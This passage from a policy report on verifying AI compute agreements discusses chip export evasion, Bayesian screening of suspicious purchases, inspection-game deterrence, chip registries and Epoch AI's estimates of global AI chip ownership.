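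The chips were often a small part of large orders covering many products and suppliers, which made them harder for American regulators to notice. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. C4ADS concludes that the institutions used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies.

The contracts support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. They record who bought the hardware and for what stated purpose, but they can't show what the chips later computed or what the buyer intended. Some of the ties are also weak. C4ADS describes Peking University's links to the defence industry as indirect, and a Chinese public university's connection to the government is not very informative.

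The table sets some of the stated purposes from C4ADS and Baptista beside the hardware.

| Buyer | Hardware | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 4 A100 chips | Communications management platform | C4ADS |
| Shanghai Maritime University (tender, not yet awarded) | 2 A800 chips and 10 gaming cards | Remote control of a container terminal | C4ADS |
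| Peking University Health Science Centre | Networking, storage and server equipment | Medical AI | C4ADS |
| Minzu University of China | Facial recognition server | Smart classrooms | C4ADS |
| A university institute | Rented access to at least 24 A100 chips | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations | Baptista |

None of these purposes is implausible for the hardware. The classroom purchase worries C4ADS because China has used facial recognition against ethnic minorities, and in that case the stated purpose could be true and still be the problem. Export controls can also apply to a purchase whose stated purpose is true. Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026, and the school may well want them for management research. But the university has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001, and American officials normally refuse licences for it whatever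 the chips are for.

Even if all 56 chips were as fast as H100s and ran together in one place, they would need about seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 57 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. In fact, they were divided among several institutions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, and 56 chips would be less than 0.01% of that. The contracts therefore show that buyers in several cities use this channel, but not that universities supply a large share of China's restricted compute or that any of these buyers was training a large model.

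C4ADS (2026) acknowledges in its full report that its figures "almost certainly understate" the volume, because the analysis covers about six months and counts only chips that the documents name. In an earlier review of over 100,000 procurement documents, C4ADS (2024) identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. CNN found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

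All these searches depend on buyers who published what they bought. The purchases may have broken American law, but the buyers were following Chinese procurement rules and had little reason to hide from their own government. Many of the notices in Costello's sample named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels, so those buyers were not using an academic cover. A project that a government wanted to keep secret would probably not issue a public tender. Procurement records can help enforcers find careless or unworried buyers, but enforcers cannot treat a lack of records as evidence that there are no careful buyers.

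### Research too small to notice

Some important AI research needs so little hardware that a developer would hardly have to disguise it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in building two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They ranged from new model designs to ways of spreading training across many chips. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then considered various limits and found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

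One of the 36 is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used a single machine with eight much older chips, and Barnett estimates that the experiments in their paper took 4 × 10^19 operations. Eight H100s could do that in about an hour and a half at the speed assumed in the earlier worked example. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because researchers only had to confirm that a faster calculation gave the same answer. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

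Barnett's figures cover only the experiments reported in successful papers, and omit failed attempts and much of the later testing. The real projects therefore used more compute than he recorded, perhaps far more. But researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to economise, and might have managed with less under a cap. The catalogue also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, and all work on improving models after their initial training.

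Scher cites Barnett's result and calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find them all, though he did not analyse the question in detail. Eight H100s, and the corresponding total of about 10^21 FLOP, would also fall below the MIRI draft's limits. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, and the finding supports its case for restricting research as well as chips, but it also means that the research restrictions would be hard to enforce.

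The absence of a hardware signal is therefore almost no evidence against small-scale prohibited research, because a group could do it on a machine that thousands of ordinary laboratories might own. An enforcer who lowered the alarm threshold to eight chips would mainly flag honest researchers.

Secret research becomes easier to detect when researchers try to use their results. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a team that wants to advance the frontier has to test its ideas at scale. He also cites work showing that the benefits of some of the most important innovations depend on the size of the training run. Larger tests need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which could reveal the results of secret research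 if someone used them there. This would not work if the project also had a large secret data centre.

The hardware used to develop innovations has also grown, roughly doubling in speed each year among those for which Barnett had figures. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and the MIRI draft considers it unclear whether projects of that size could be detected. But the trend comes from years when the leading laboratories had abundant compute. Barnett expects that researchers under a strict cap would run smaller experiments and look for ideas that needed fewer chips.

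### The cost of suspicion

Most unusual research is honest. New ideas often look strange before they succeed, and researchers have ordinary reasons to own more hardware than their published work seems to need. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, carried by LexisNexis, found that the number of high-end chips at a Chinese university directly affects its recruitment and research. One professor in Beijing advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200 chips. An American export official may object to how the laboratory got them, but someone running a secret project would be unlikely to advertise them.

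Suspicion also harms the people who fall under it. Kwon and Casper warn that an exemption drawn too narrowly would burden legitimate research and could discourage useful experiments, while one drawn too broadly would create loopholes. Scher lists the suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and political repression among the dangers of badly designed verification. Universities and small laboratories are probably the most exposed, because their researchers may have to stop running experiments to answer an inquiry that a large company could leave to its lawyers. Delays could also set a doctoral student back a year, or persuade a researcher to choose a safer topic.

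For these reasons, an enforcer should begin with questions that an honest group can answer cheaply.

### Testing a stated research purpose

The enforcer can start with publications, which it can read without the institute's help. If the 4,000 chips are for protein research, someone at the institute should have a record in that field, and papers or datasets should appear in time. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already analyses open scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards, and suggests doing the same for AI research. A lack of papers is weak evidence by itself, because the project may be new or its results may be trade secrets. Real papers don't prove that the institute is using all its chips legitimately either, since a few biologists could publish good work using a small fraction of them.

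Staffing is harder to fake for long. A protein project needs people who understand proteins, and an enforcer could ask who they are, when they joined and what they do. A supposed protein institute with dozens of specialists in training large language models and no biologists would be suspicious. Finding such specialists alongside biologists is weaker evidence, because modern biology also employs people who know how to train large models. Staffing will also become a less useful signal as AI systems take over more of the research, since a project may then need few human experts of any kind.

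The enforcer should then compare the hardware with the stated aim by asking how large a model the institute plans to train, on how much data, and how it arrived at 4,000 chips. The answers should lead to an estimate of the operations required, which an independent specialist could check against similar projects. The rest of the order is relevant too. C4ADS notes that high-speed networking equipment multiplies the computing power of the chips it connects, so an institute that wanted to run many small, separate jobs should be able to explain why it bought so much networking equipment. It may have a good reason, such as sharing the cluster among several departments or leaving room to grow.

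An organisation that invents a story after the purchase can make it fit whatever the enforcer already knows. Scher therefore considers requiring high-risk organisations to register controlled research plans in advance and to keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs for inspectors. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deception harder to excuse. If the institute had registered a protein project and its logs later showed months of training on web pages and code, it could not defend itself by saying that nobody had asked about its plans. If it had changed those plans for an honest reason, the dated records would help it prove that.

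## What theory says a suspicious signal is worth

Testing a stated research purpose takes specialists and time, so an enforcer can do it for only some of the organisations it watches. Economists have long studied similar problems in lending and insurance, and game theorists have modelled arms inspections since the early 1960s. These models can show how much a suspicious order should raise the enforcer's estimate of the chance that the buyer is cheating, and how likely punishment has to be to deter cheating, but they can't establish whether the institute with 4,000 chips is guilty.

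### Hidden facts, hidden actions and the cost of checking

Economists distinguish two forms of information asymmetry. Hidden information is a fact that only one party knows when the two make a deal, such as what the institute wants its chips for. Hidden action is something one party does later that the other cannot see, such as the jobs the institute runs once the chips arrive. An export agency deciding on a licence mainly faces hidden information, and it can demand evidence before it agrees. After delivery, it faces hidden action and has to rely on monitoring and the threat of punishment.

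The economist Robert Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what two people should do when one of them can check a fact that only the other knows, but checking costs money. In his model, one person has an uncertain income and only that person learns how large it is. An audit would reveal it to the other person without error. The two agree in advance on the payments and on which reports of income lead to an audit.

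Under Townsend's assumptions, the best agreement resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender audits the borrower only if they report an income too low to pay it. Without these audits, a borrower with a high income would gain by reporting a low one.

An AI enforcer could likewise concentrate on the reports that a violator would want to fake. A developer that declares a run above California's threshold and accepts the legal duties has little to gain from lying about the run's size. But one that owns thousands of chips and reports only small runs, or claims a research exemption, is like the borrower who reports a low income, and should expect a check even though its claim may well be true.

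Townsend also found that random audits can work better than always auditing the same reports. The possibility of an audit may be enough to keep people honest, and the parties save the cost of audits that don't happen. However, he assumed that every audit reveals the truth. AI audits are far less reliable, as Goyal and colleagues found when they simulated auditors looking for dishonest developers.

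### What one signal shows about 10,000 buyers

Suppose an enforcer screens 10,000 buyers of AI chips for unusual orders, and 5 of the buyers are violators. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests one version of such a screen, in which governments would require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Assume the screen flags 90% of violators and 2% of honest buyers. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any others.

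On average, the screen flags 4.5 of the 5 violators and about 200 of the 9,995 honest buyers, so only 2.2% of the roughly 204 flagged buyers are guilty. A flagged buyer is almost certainly innocent, even though the screen catches 90% of violators and clears 98% of honest buyers. The base rate, which is the share of violators among all buyers watched, is only 0.05%, so the 2% of honest buyers flagged by mistake far outnumber the violators caught.

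The flag is still useful, because it makes guilt about 44 times more likely than before and cuts the list from 10,000 names to 204. Among the buyers without a flag, only about one in 20,000 is a violator.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal. It is the rate at which the signal appears among violators divided by the rate among honest buyers, which is 90/2 = 45 for this screen. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, takes a simple form when written in odds:

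odds of guilt after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999. Multiplying by 45 gives 45 to 1,999, which is again a probability of 2.2%. Flagging fewer honest buyers would improve the screen more than catching more violators. If the screen caught all 5 violators, the guilty share of flagged buyers would rise only to 2.4%. If it flagged 0.2% of honest buyers instead of 2%, the share would rise to 18%.

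Real false-alarm rates can be very uncertain. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers flagging buildings whose electricity use stays nearly constant day and night, as it would if AI chips ran there nonstop. Among measured buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, 6 of 796 (0.8%) fitted the pattern. The corresponding share was about 0.002% in a computer model designed to represent all American commercial buildings. The likelihood ratio would be hundreds of times higher if the true rate were 0.002% rather than 0.8%.

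The base rate is even harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of undetected violators. It also depends on how many innocent parties resemble the guilty ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of those. If 5 violators were hiding among the large data centres, one flagged by the same screen would have between about a 15% and 40% chance of being guilty. If they were hiding among a million businesses, the chance would be about 0.02%.

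### What a second signal adds

Suppose the enforcer adds a second screen of equal strength that uses different evidence, such as whether the buyer employs people who could do the work it describes. If the two signals are independent, an honest buyer flagged by the first screen is no more likely than any other honest buyer to trigger the second. About 4 of the 4.5 flagged violators remain, along with 4 of the 200 honest buyers, so a buyer flagged by both screens has about a 50% chance of being guilty. A third independent signal of the same strength would raise that chance to 98%.

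Correlated signals add much less. An order, its invoice and its customs record are nearly a single observation, and a new cloud company might both place a large order and have few staff simply because it is new. If half the honest buyers flagged by the first screen also triggered the second, about 100 of them would remain, and only 3.9% of the twice-flagged buyers would be guilty. The second signal's likelihood ratio would fall from 45 to 1.8. An enforcer should therefore check whether one innocent explanation could account for both signals before multiplying their likelihood ratios.

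An enforcer could also investigate every buyer that either screen flags. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection, and here that chance would rise from 90% to 99%. But the enforcer would have to investigate about 400 buyers, nearly all of them innocent. Investigating only the buyers that both screens flag would lower the detection rate to 81% and leave about 8 to investigate. The choice depends on how much harm a missed violator could do and how much an investigation would burden everyone involved.

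### When silence counts as a signal

An honest buyer can often clear itself faster than an enforcer could, by opening its records. Suppose four institutes have the same number of chips, and their logs would leave 0%, 20%, 50% and 90% of last year's chip time unexplained. An enforcer who can't tell them apart assumes the average, 40%, for each. The first two look better if they show their logs. The average for the remaining two is then 70%, so the institute with 50% also gains by showing its logs. Only the worst one stays silent, and the enforcer can infer that its logs would look worse than the others'.

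Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, similarly assume that a government will reveal a fact if it can and would benefit from doing so, whether or not an agreement requires it.

The argument works only if honest parties can easily prove their innocence and the enforcer knows it. In the example of 10,000 buyers, suppose 95% of the honest ones supply proof when asked and no violator can. About 500 honest buyers then stay silent along with the 5 violators, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 20. If only half of the honest buyers supply proof, the ratio drops to 2, and silence is only weak evidence of a violation.

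Many honest developers would hesitate to share their logs because the logs contain trade secrets or personal data, or a small laboratory has nobody to prepare them. An enforcer can make silence stronger evidence of wrongdoing by making innocence easier to prove, for example with a standard log format and a confidential reviewer. Otherwise it may mistake caution for guilt, as American officials did when Iraq resisted weapons inspections before the 2003 war.

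### How likely punishment has to be

A signal can also prevent violations by making punishment more likely. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in Avenhaus and Canty's book on verification (1996), examines which inspection strategies deter violations and whether deterrence can be quantified. It uses inspection games, which are mathematical models in which an inspector decides how to check and the inspected party decides whether to obey.

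Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the basic condition. Let a party that obeys receive zero. A violator who escapes detection gains G, while one who is caught loses the penalty P and gets none of the gain. If p is the chance of being caught, a violator can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × P

Obeying is the better choice when this amount is below zero. Rearranging gives

p > G / (G + P)

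Cheating therefore pays only if the chance of being caught is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. The table applies this condition to a violation worth $1 billion.

| Penalty if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.9% |
| $100 million | 91% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 9% |

With the $1 million fine, cheating would still be profitable at a 99% chance of being caught. A 1% chance of gaining $1 billion is worth $10 million, while the expected fine is about $1 million. Larger fines help but may not be enough. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If cheating would gain it €1 billion, the fine alone would deter it only at a chance of being caught above 77%.

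These figures assume that a caught violator loses the whole gain, which an enforcer might ensure by seizing the chips or having the model deleted. If the violator has already sold the chips or copied the weights, it keeps the gain even if caught, and deterrence requires p > G / P. A $1 million fine then cannot deter a violation worth $1 billion, even if detection is certain.

A violator counts as "caught" here only if punished, not just flagged. Suppose the enforcer in the earlier example can carry out 20 investigations a year and each one establishes the truth. If it picks 20 of the 204 flagged buyers at random, a violator has a 9% chance of being caught, and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter violations. The second independent screen leaves only 8 buyers, so the enforcer can investigate them all. The chance of being caught rises to 81%, and a penalty of about a quarter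 of the gain is enough. The second screen lets a few more violators through, but it improves deterrence because the enforcer no longer uses most of its investigations on innocent buyers.

False alarms also weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding. Avenhaus adds a cost for honest parties who come under suspicion. Suppose the gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught are both $1 billion, and an honest party has a 20% chance of a false alarm that costs it $500 million. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then rises from 50% to 55%.

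*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause advanced AI development. In its example, each country gets 2.5 units of value from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other country catches it and the race resumes. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%, is enough to deter cheating.

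A country that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a regime can deter a calculating government but still give little protection against a reckless one. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for.

Detection also has to come early enough for a response. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a 2001 paper, models an inspection game in which the inspector must find a violation within a "critical time". In Gan's model, the time available for detection shrinks because the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project launched later would need less time to catch up. In a 36-month pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it stays affordable until about month 32, when too little of the pause remains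 for a secret project to catch up before open development restarts. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

All these calculations treat a company or a government as one decision-maker who knows the odds and weighs everything on a single scale. Real violators may badly misjudge their chance of being caught. An executive may fear prison more than any fine on the company. Fines may not deter a government that considers advanced AI vital to its survival. Many organisations obey the rules without making any such calculation. Avenhaus and Canty observe that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

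### How violators adapt to a known signal

The likelihood ratio of 45 assumes that violators haven't changed their behaviour in response to the screen. Once they know what it looks for, some will avoid it. If only 30% of violators still triggered it, the ratio would fall to 15 and fewer than 1% of flagged buyers would be guilty. If violators triggered it no more often than honest buyers, a flag would carry no information. Wasil and colleagues consider monitoring methods that need no cooperation from the suspected country and list a possible way to evade each one. They recommend using several methods together so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another.

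Adding detection methods doesn't help if they all cover the same route to a violation. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If a violator has a 90% chance of being caught at a declared data centre and a 20% chance at an undeclared one, deterrence depends on the 20% chance. A violator might still take the riskier route for practical reasons, such as the cost of building a second site.

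Avoiding a signal usually takes extra time or money. Parshall points out that an operator who ran a hidden cluster only half the time, to look more like an ordinary business, would halve its effective number of chips. The institute's 4,000 chips would then need almost 20 months instead of almost 10 to reach California's threshold. Buying twice as many chips would avoid the delay, but would cost more and create more records for an enforcer to find. A screen that rarely catches anyone may therefore still be slowing violators down, although its record of flags would not show this.

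Malik showed in 1990 that higher fines can backfire by giving violators more reason to spend money on avoiding detection. This complicates Becker's 1968 argument, which *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* recounts, that a regulator facing costly detection should raise fines to the maximum and check less often. The $10 billion penalty in the table might therefore need a better detection system than the formula implies.

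Enforcers respond to incentives too. Avenhaus uses the example of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would bring in no fines, and the operator would be tempted to employ fewer of them. Passengers would then start dodging fares again, so in the model some fare-dodging always persists. Real dodgers also adapt, and Avenhaus reports that habitual ones often recognise the inspectors before a check begins.

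Avenhaus and Canty would solve the first problem by having the inspector announce a strategy in advance and credibly commit to it. An AI enforcer could publish the share of buyers it will check each year, while keeping their names secret until the checks begin. It could also have a budget that doesn't depend on finding violations. The number of random inspections needed would depend on what sensors can detect, which a later section covers.

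### When inspections reveal too much

In the models so far, the burden of monitoring is money and staff. Coe and Vaynman argue that for rival states, the exposure of secrets is usually a more serious problem. Monitoring under an agreement must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war or an arms race. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

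In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Deals become harder when a state keeps other secrets in the same places as the restricted activity. Inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, at a time when it had no such weapons left to hide.

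Their other cases fit the same pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without anyone's permission. They did not agree to limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. The evidence is largely what officials wrote about their fears, which is a good guide to why they refused but a weaker guide to what they would have accepted without those fears.

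Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be more intrusive when the restricted activity is small, quick to carry out or similar to civilian work, and AI has several of these features. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but that a ban limited to superintelligence is more likely to succeed. States could keep large training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors at one site would learn little about the other. The benefits of such a ban might also be large enough for states to accept some exposure.

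Better instruments can make it easier to verify compliance without exposing secrets. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible partly because the United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An equivalent device for AI would confirm whether a training run had exceeded a limit without exposing the data, code or weights.

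States could also let a neutral body inspect and report only whether each side was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the penetration of the Iraq inspections gives them reason for doubt. Gan leaves the risk of leaks out of his calculations, so rival governments might refuse monitoring that is affordable in his model.

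## Chip purchases and the count of the world's AI chips

Counting chips would expose fewer secrets than inspecting training runs, because records of sales and shipments contain none of a developer's data, code or weights. Sellers and customs offices already keep many of these records, so an enforcer could start with them before any treaty gave it access to a data centre.

### Why proposals start with chips

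In an advisory brief on verification, the United Nations (2025) called compute one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing, because frontier AI requires it. Chips also come from very few companies. An AI chip combines a processor, high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats these as the parts whose supply can limit production. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

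Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could monitor this production and, in the worst case, halt it. Each finished chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so its owner has good reason to keep track of it.

The main alternative to tracking chips is to look for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would do both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Hidden buildings may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violator might not need a large building but would still need the chips.

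The argument from a narrow supply chain is weaker for China, because Huawei sells its own Ascend chips there and any detailed records are under Chinese control. Secret chip factories are a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips today, but that it would become feasible if a violation required much less compute. Sastry and colleagues warned that careless attempts to govern AI through compute could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power.

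### Who holds a record at each step

Nvidia often doesn't sell to the organisation that will run its chips. It delivers them to a manufacturer that builds them into servers, and the servers may then pass through a distributor or a cloud company. The table shows the steps in this route.

| Step | Who holds a record | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC and the memory makers | Quantities made for each chip designer |
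| First sale | Nvidia or another designer | Type, number, price and first customer |
| Assembly and resale | Server manufacturers and distributors | The next buyer and the delivery address |
| Border crossing | Customs offices on both sides | Declared goods, value, origin and destination |
| Installation | The data centre's operator and its electricity supplier | Chips on site and the power available to them |
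| Use | The cloud company or developer | Who used the chips, for how long and for which jobs |

The early records are the easiest to collect because few companies hold them. The later ones are more useful for identifying the end user, but thousands of organisations in many countries hold them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, and that chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later. A chip that has left one record and not yet appeared in the next may therefore still be in transit.

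Enforcers can learn the most by comparing records that ought to agree. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but trade figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as two countries classifying a product differently or disagreeing about where a shipment began. Enforcers can use totals like these to decide which trade route to examine, but not to identify a company.

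### Unusual purchases and their innocent explanations

The most obvious warning sign is an order too large for the buyer's revenue, staff or stated purpose. In one case, American prosecutors allege that a company bought far more servers than it could store or use, according to Epoch AI's report on smuggling. But honest companies also place orders that are very large for their current size when investors or lenders expect them to grow. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had 17,000 processors at the end of 2022 and 250,000 two years later. A rule that compared each order with the previous year's revenue would probably have flagged CoreWeave repeatedly. An enforcer could ask such a buyer for its loan agreements and customer contracts, which a real business of that size should have.

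A new company with no history may also be a front, but developers and investors often set up a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project. Such a company could have no past sales and hardly any employees, and still belong to one of the world's largest firms. Epoch AI notes that some of the data centres it attributes to Elon Musk's company xAI have joint owners, as will Meta's planned Hyperion site.

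Payment by a third party is suspicious because it can conceal who wants the chips. But it can also be innocent, since a lender, leasing company or parent company may pay under the same financing arrangements. A single special-purpose vehicle could therefore trigger three correlated alarms, because it is new, has no staff and uses someone else's money.

A buyer who splits one purchase into several orders can keep each below the size that prompts a seller to check. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory site visit by Nvidia, and the institute's order for 4,000 chips is about that size. Honest buyers split orders too, because chips are scarce and a data centre may open one hall at a time. CoreWeave's power capacity, for example, grew by 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in the four quarters of 2025. Adding up everything a buyer and its affiliates ordered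 in a year would remove the advantage of splitting without penalising anyone for buying in stages.

Chips also need a building and electricity. CoreWeave's disclosures imply about 1,470 watts for each H100 or similar chip, including its share of the servers and other computing equipment. At that rate, the institute's 4,000 chips would need about 6 megawatts before cooling. If the institute has no lease or power contract on that scale, the chips may be somewhere else. Journalists reported a discrepancy of this kind at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. They found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000.

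A missing electricity contract may only mean that the buyer rents space and the landlord pays for the power, or that the chips are waiting in storage. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 79,000 chips waiting for power at the end of 2025, and it models the typical wait as about five weeks by late 2025. But at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the institute would have $120 million to $160 million of idle hardware losing value as newer models come out. A gap of a few months is therefore ordinary, while a gap of a year would need a good explanation.

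### Tools for following the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. In the fullest version, governments would follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else. If this worked, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could go missing afterwards.

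Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start a registry immediately with simple methods. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The obstacle is getting permission to enter. As of late 2026, an international registry is still a proposal, and the closest substitutes are the sellers' own records and public estimates.

Customer checks are further along. Besides the controls on remote use, American licences for selling H200s to China require the seller to identify and document downstream users and restrict resale, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit this well once the chips are in China, because companies can redirect hardware after it arrives and the line between civilian and military users is blurred.

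Cloud companies are in some ways better placed than chip sellers to check customers. They already measure each customer's use to bill for it, and they can cut off access at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on overseas data centres uses this advantage indirectly. The Remote Access Security Act would go further and bring cloud services themselves under export-control law. As of February 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the bill and Congress was still considering it. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted considered conditions on overseas data centres "quite doable", because the government can attach them to the export of the chips. Foreign customers of data centres inside the United States raise harder legal questions.

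Cloud checks would probably apply only above some amount of computing. Several of the experts said that if a customer could divide a job among about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare payments, identities and timing across accounts, and most of those affected would be lawful users such as academics and start-ups. Other experts replied that frontier training uses far more compute than ordinary work, so a well-chosen threshold could still exempt most customers.

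Financial intelligence would use banks' records of large or unusual payments for AI hardware. Only two of the eight proposals include it, and both treat it as just an idea so far. A bank could see who paid and whether the money came through an unexpected country, which would especially help identify third-party payments. It would not see how many chips arrived or where they went, so its reports would be most useful alongside sales records.

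Location verification would track chips after delivery. In one design, a chip replies to messages from several servers whose positions are known, and the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that takes 2 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 300 kilometres. Each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting that key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

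Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in. In February 2026, Tang and Tran wrote that it appeared to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would exclude the H100s in the institute's order. Early demonstrations of location checks were accurate to a few hundred miles. That could cause false alarms near borders, but it would be enough to alert an enforcer to chips that stop replying or turn up in the wrong country.

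### Epoch AI's count

The count that Koopmanschap and Barten used in July 2026 comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Epoch put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

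These units are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI described 1 million H100-equivalents in April as about 5% of its total count, which implies about 20 million overall. The number of physical chips is different. For example, CoreWeave's 520,000 processors count as about 852,000 H100-equivalents because many are faster than an H100.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company owns from financial data, without tracking or inspecting the chips themselves. It estimates total sales from the sellers' revenue and average prices, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia told investors that five large cloud and internet companies accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI combines these figures and checks them against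 what the companies report spending on equipment.

The estimate for CoreWeave rests on firmer evidence and shows how an enforcer might test a company's disclosures. CoreWeave reported adding 197,000 processors and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or about 1,470 watts per processor. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that, allowing for newer models that draw more power. Epoch AI then calculated that CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion from renting them out, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Such a close match between power, chips and revenue would be difficult to arrange if a large part of the fleet were missing or secretly used for something else.

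Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The "other" owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national projects in countries such as France and Canada, and the carmaker Tesla, which reported owning 120,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips are probably counted in this group too, because the figure for China is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of what China bought legally or made itself.

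Public sources reveal much less about where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. The catalogue focused on the biggest and most visible sites, so a government with legal powers could do better.

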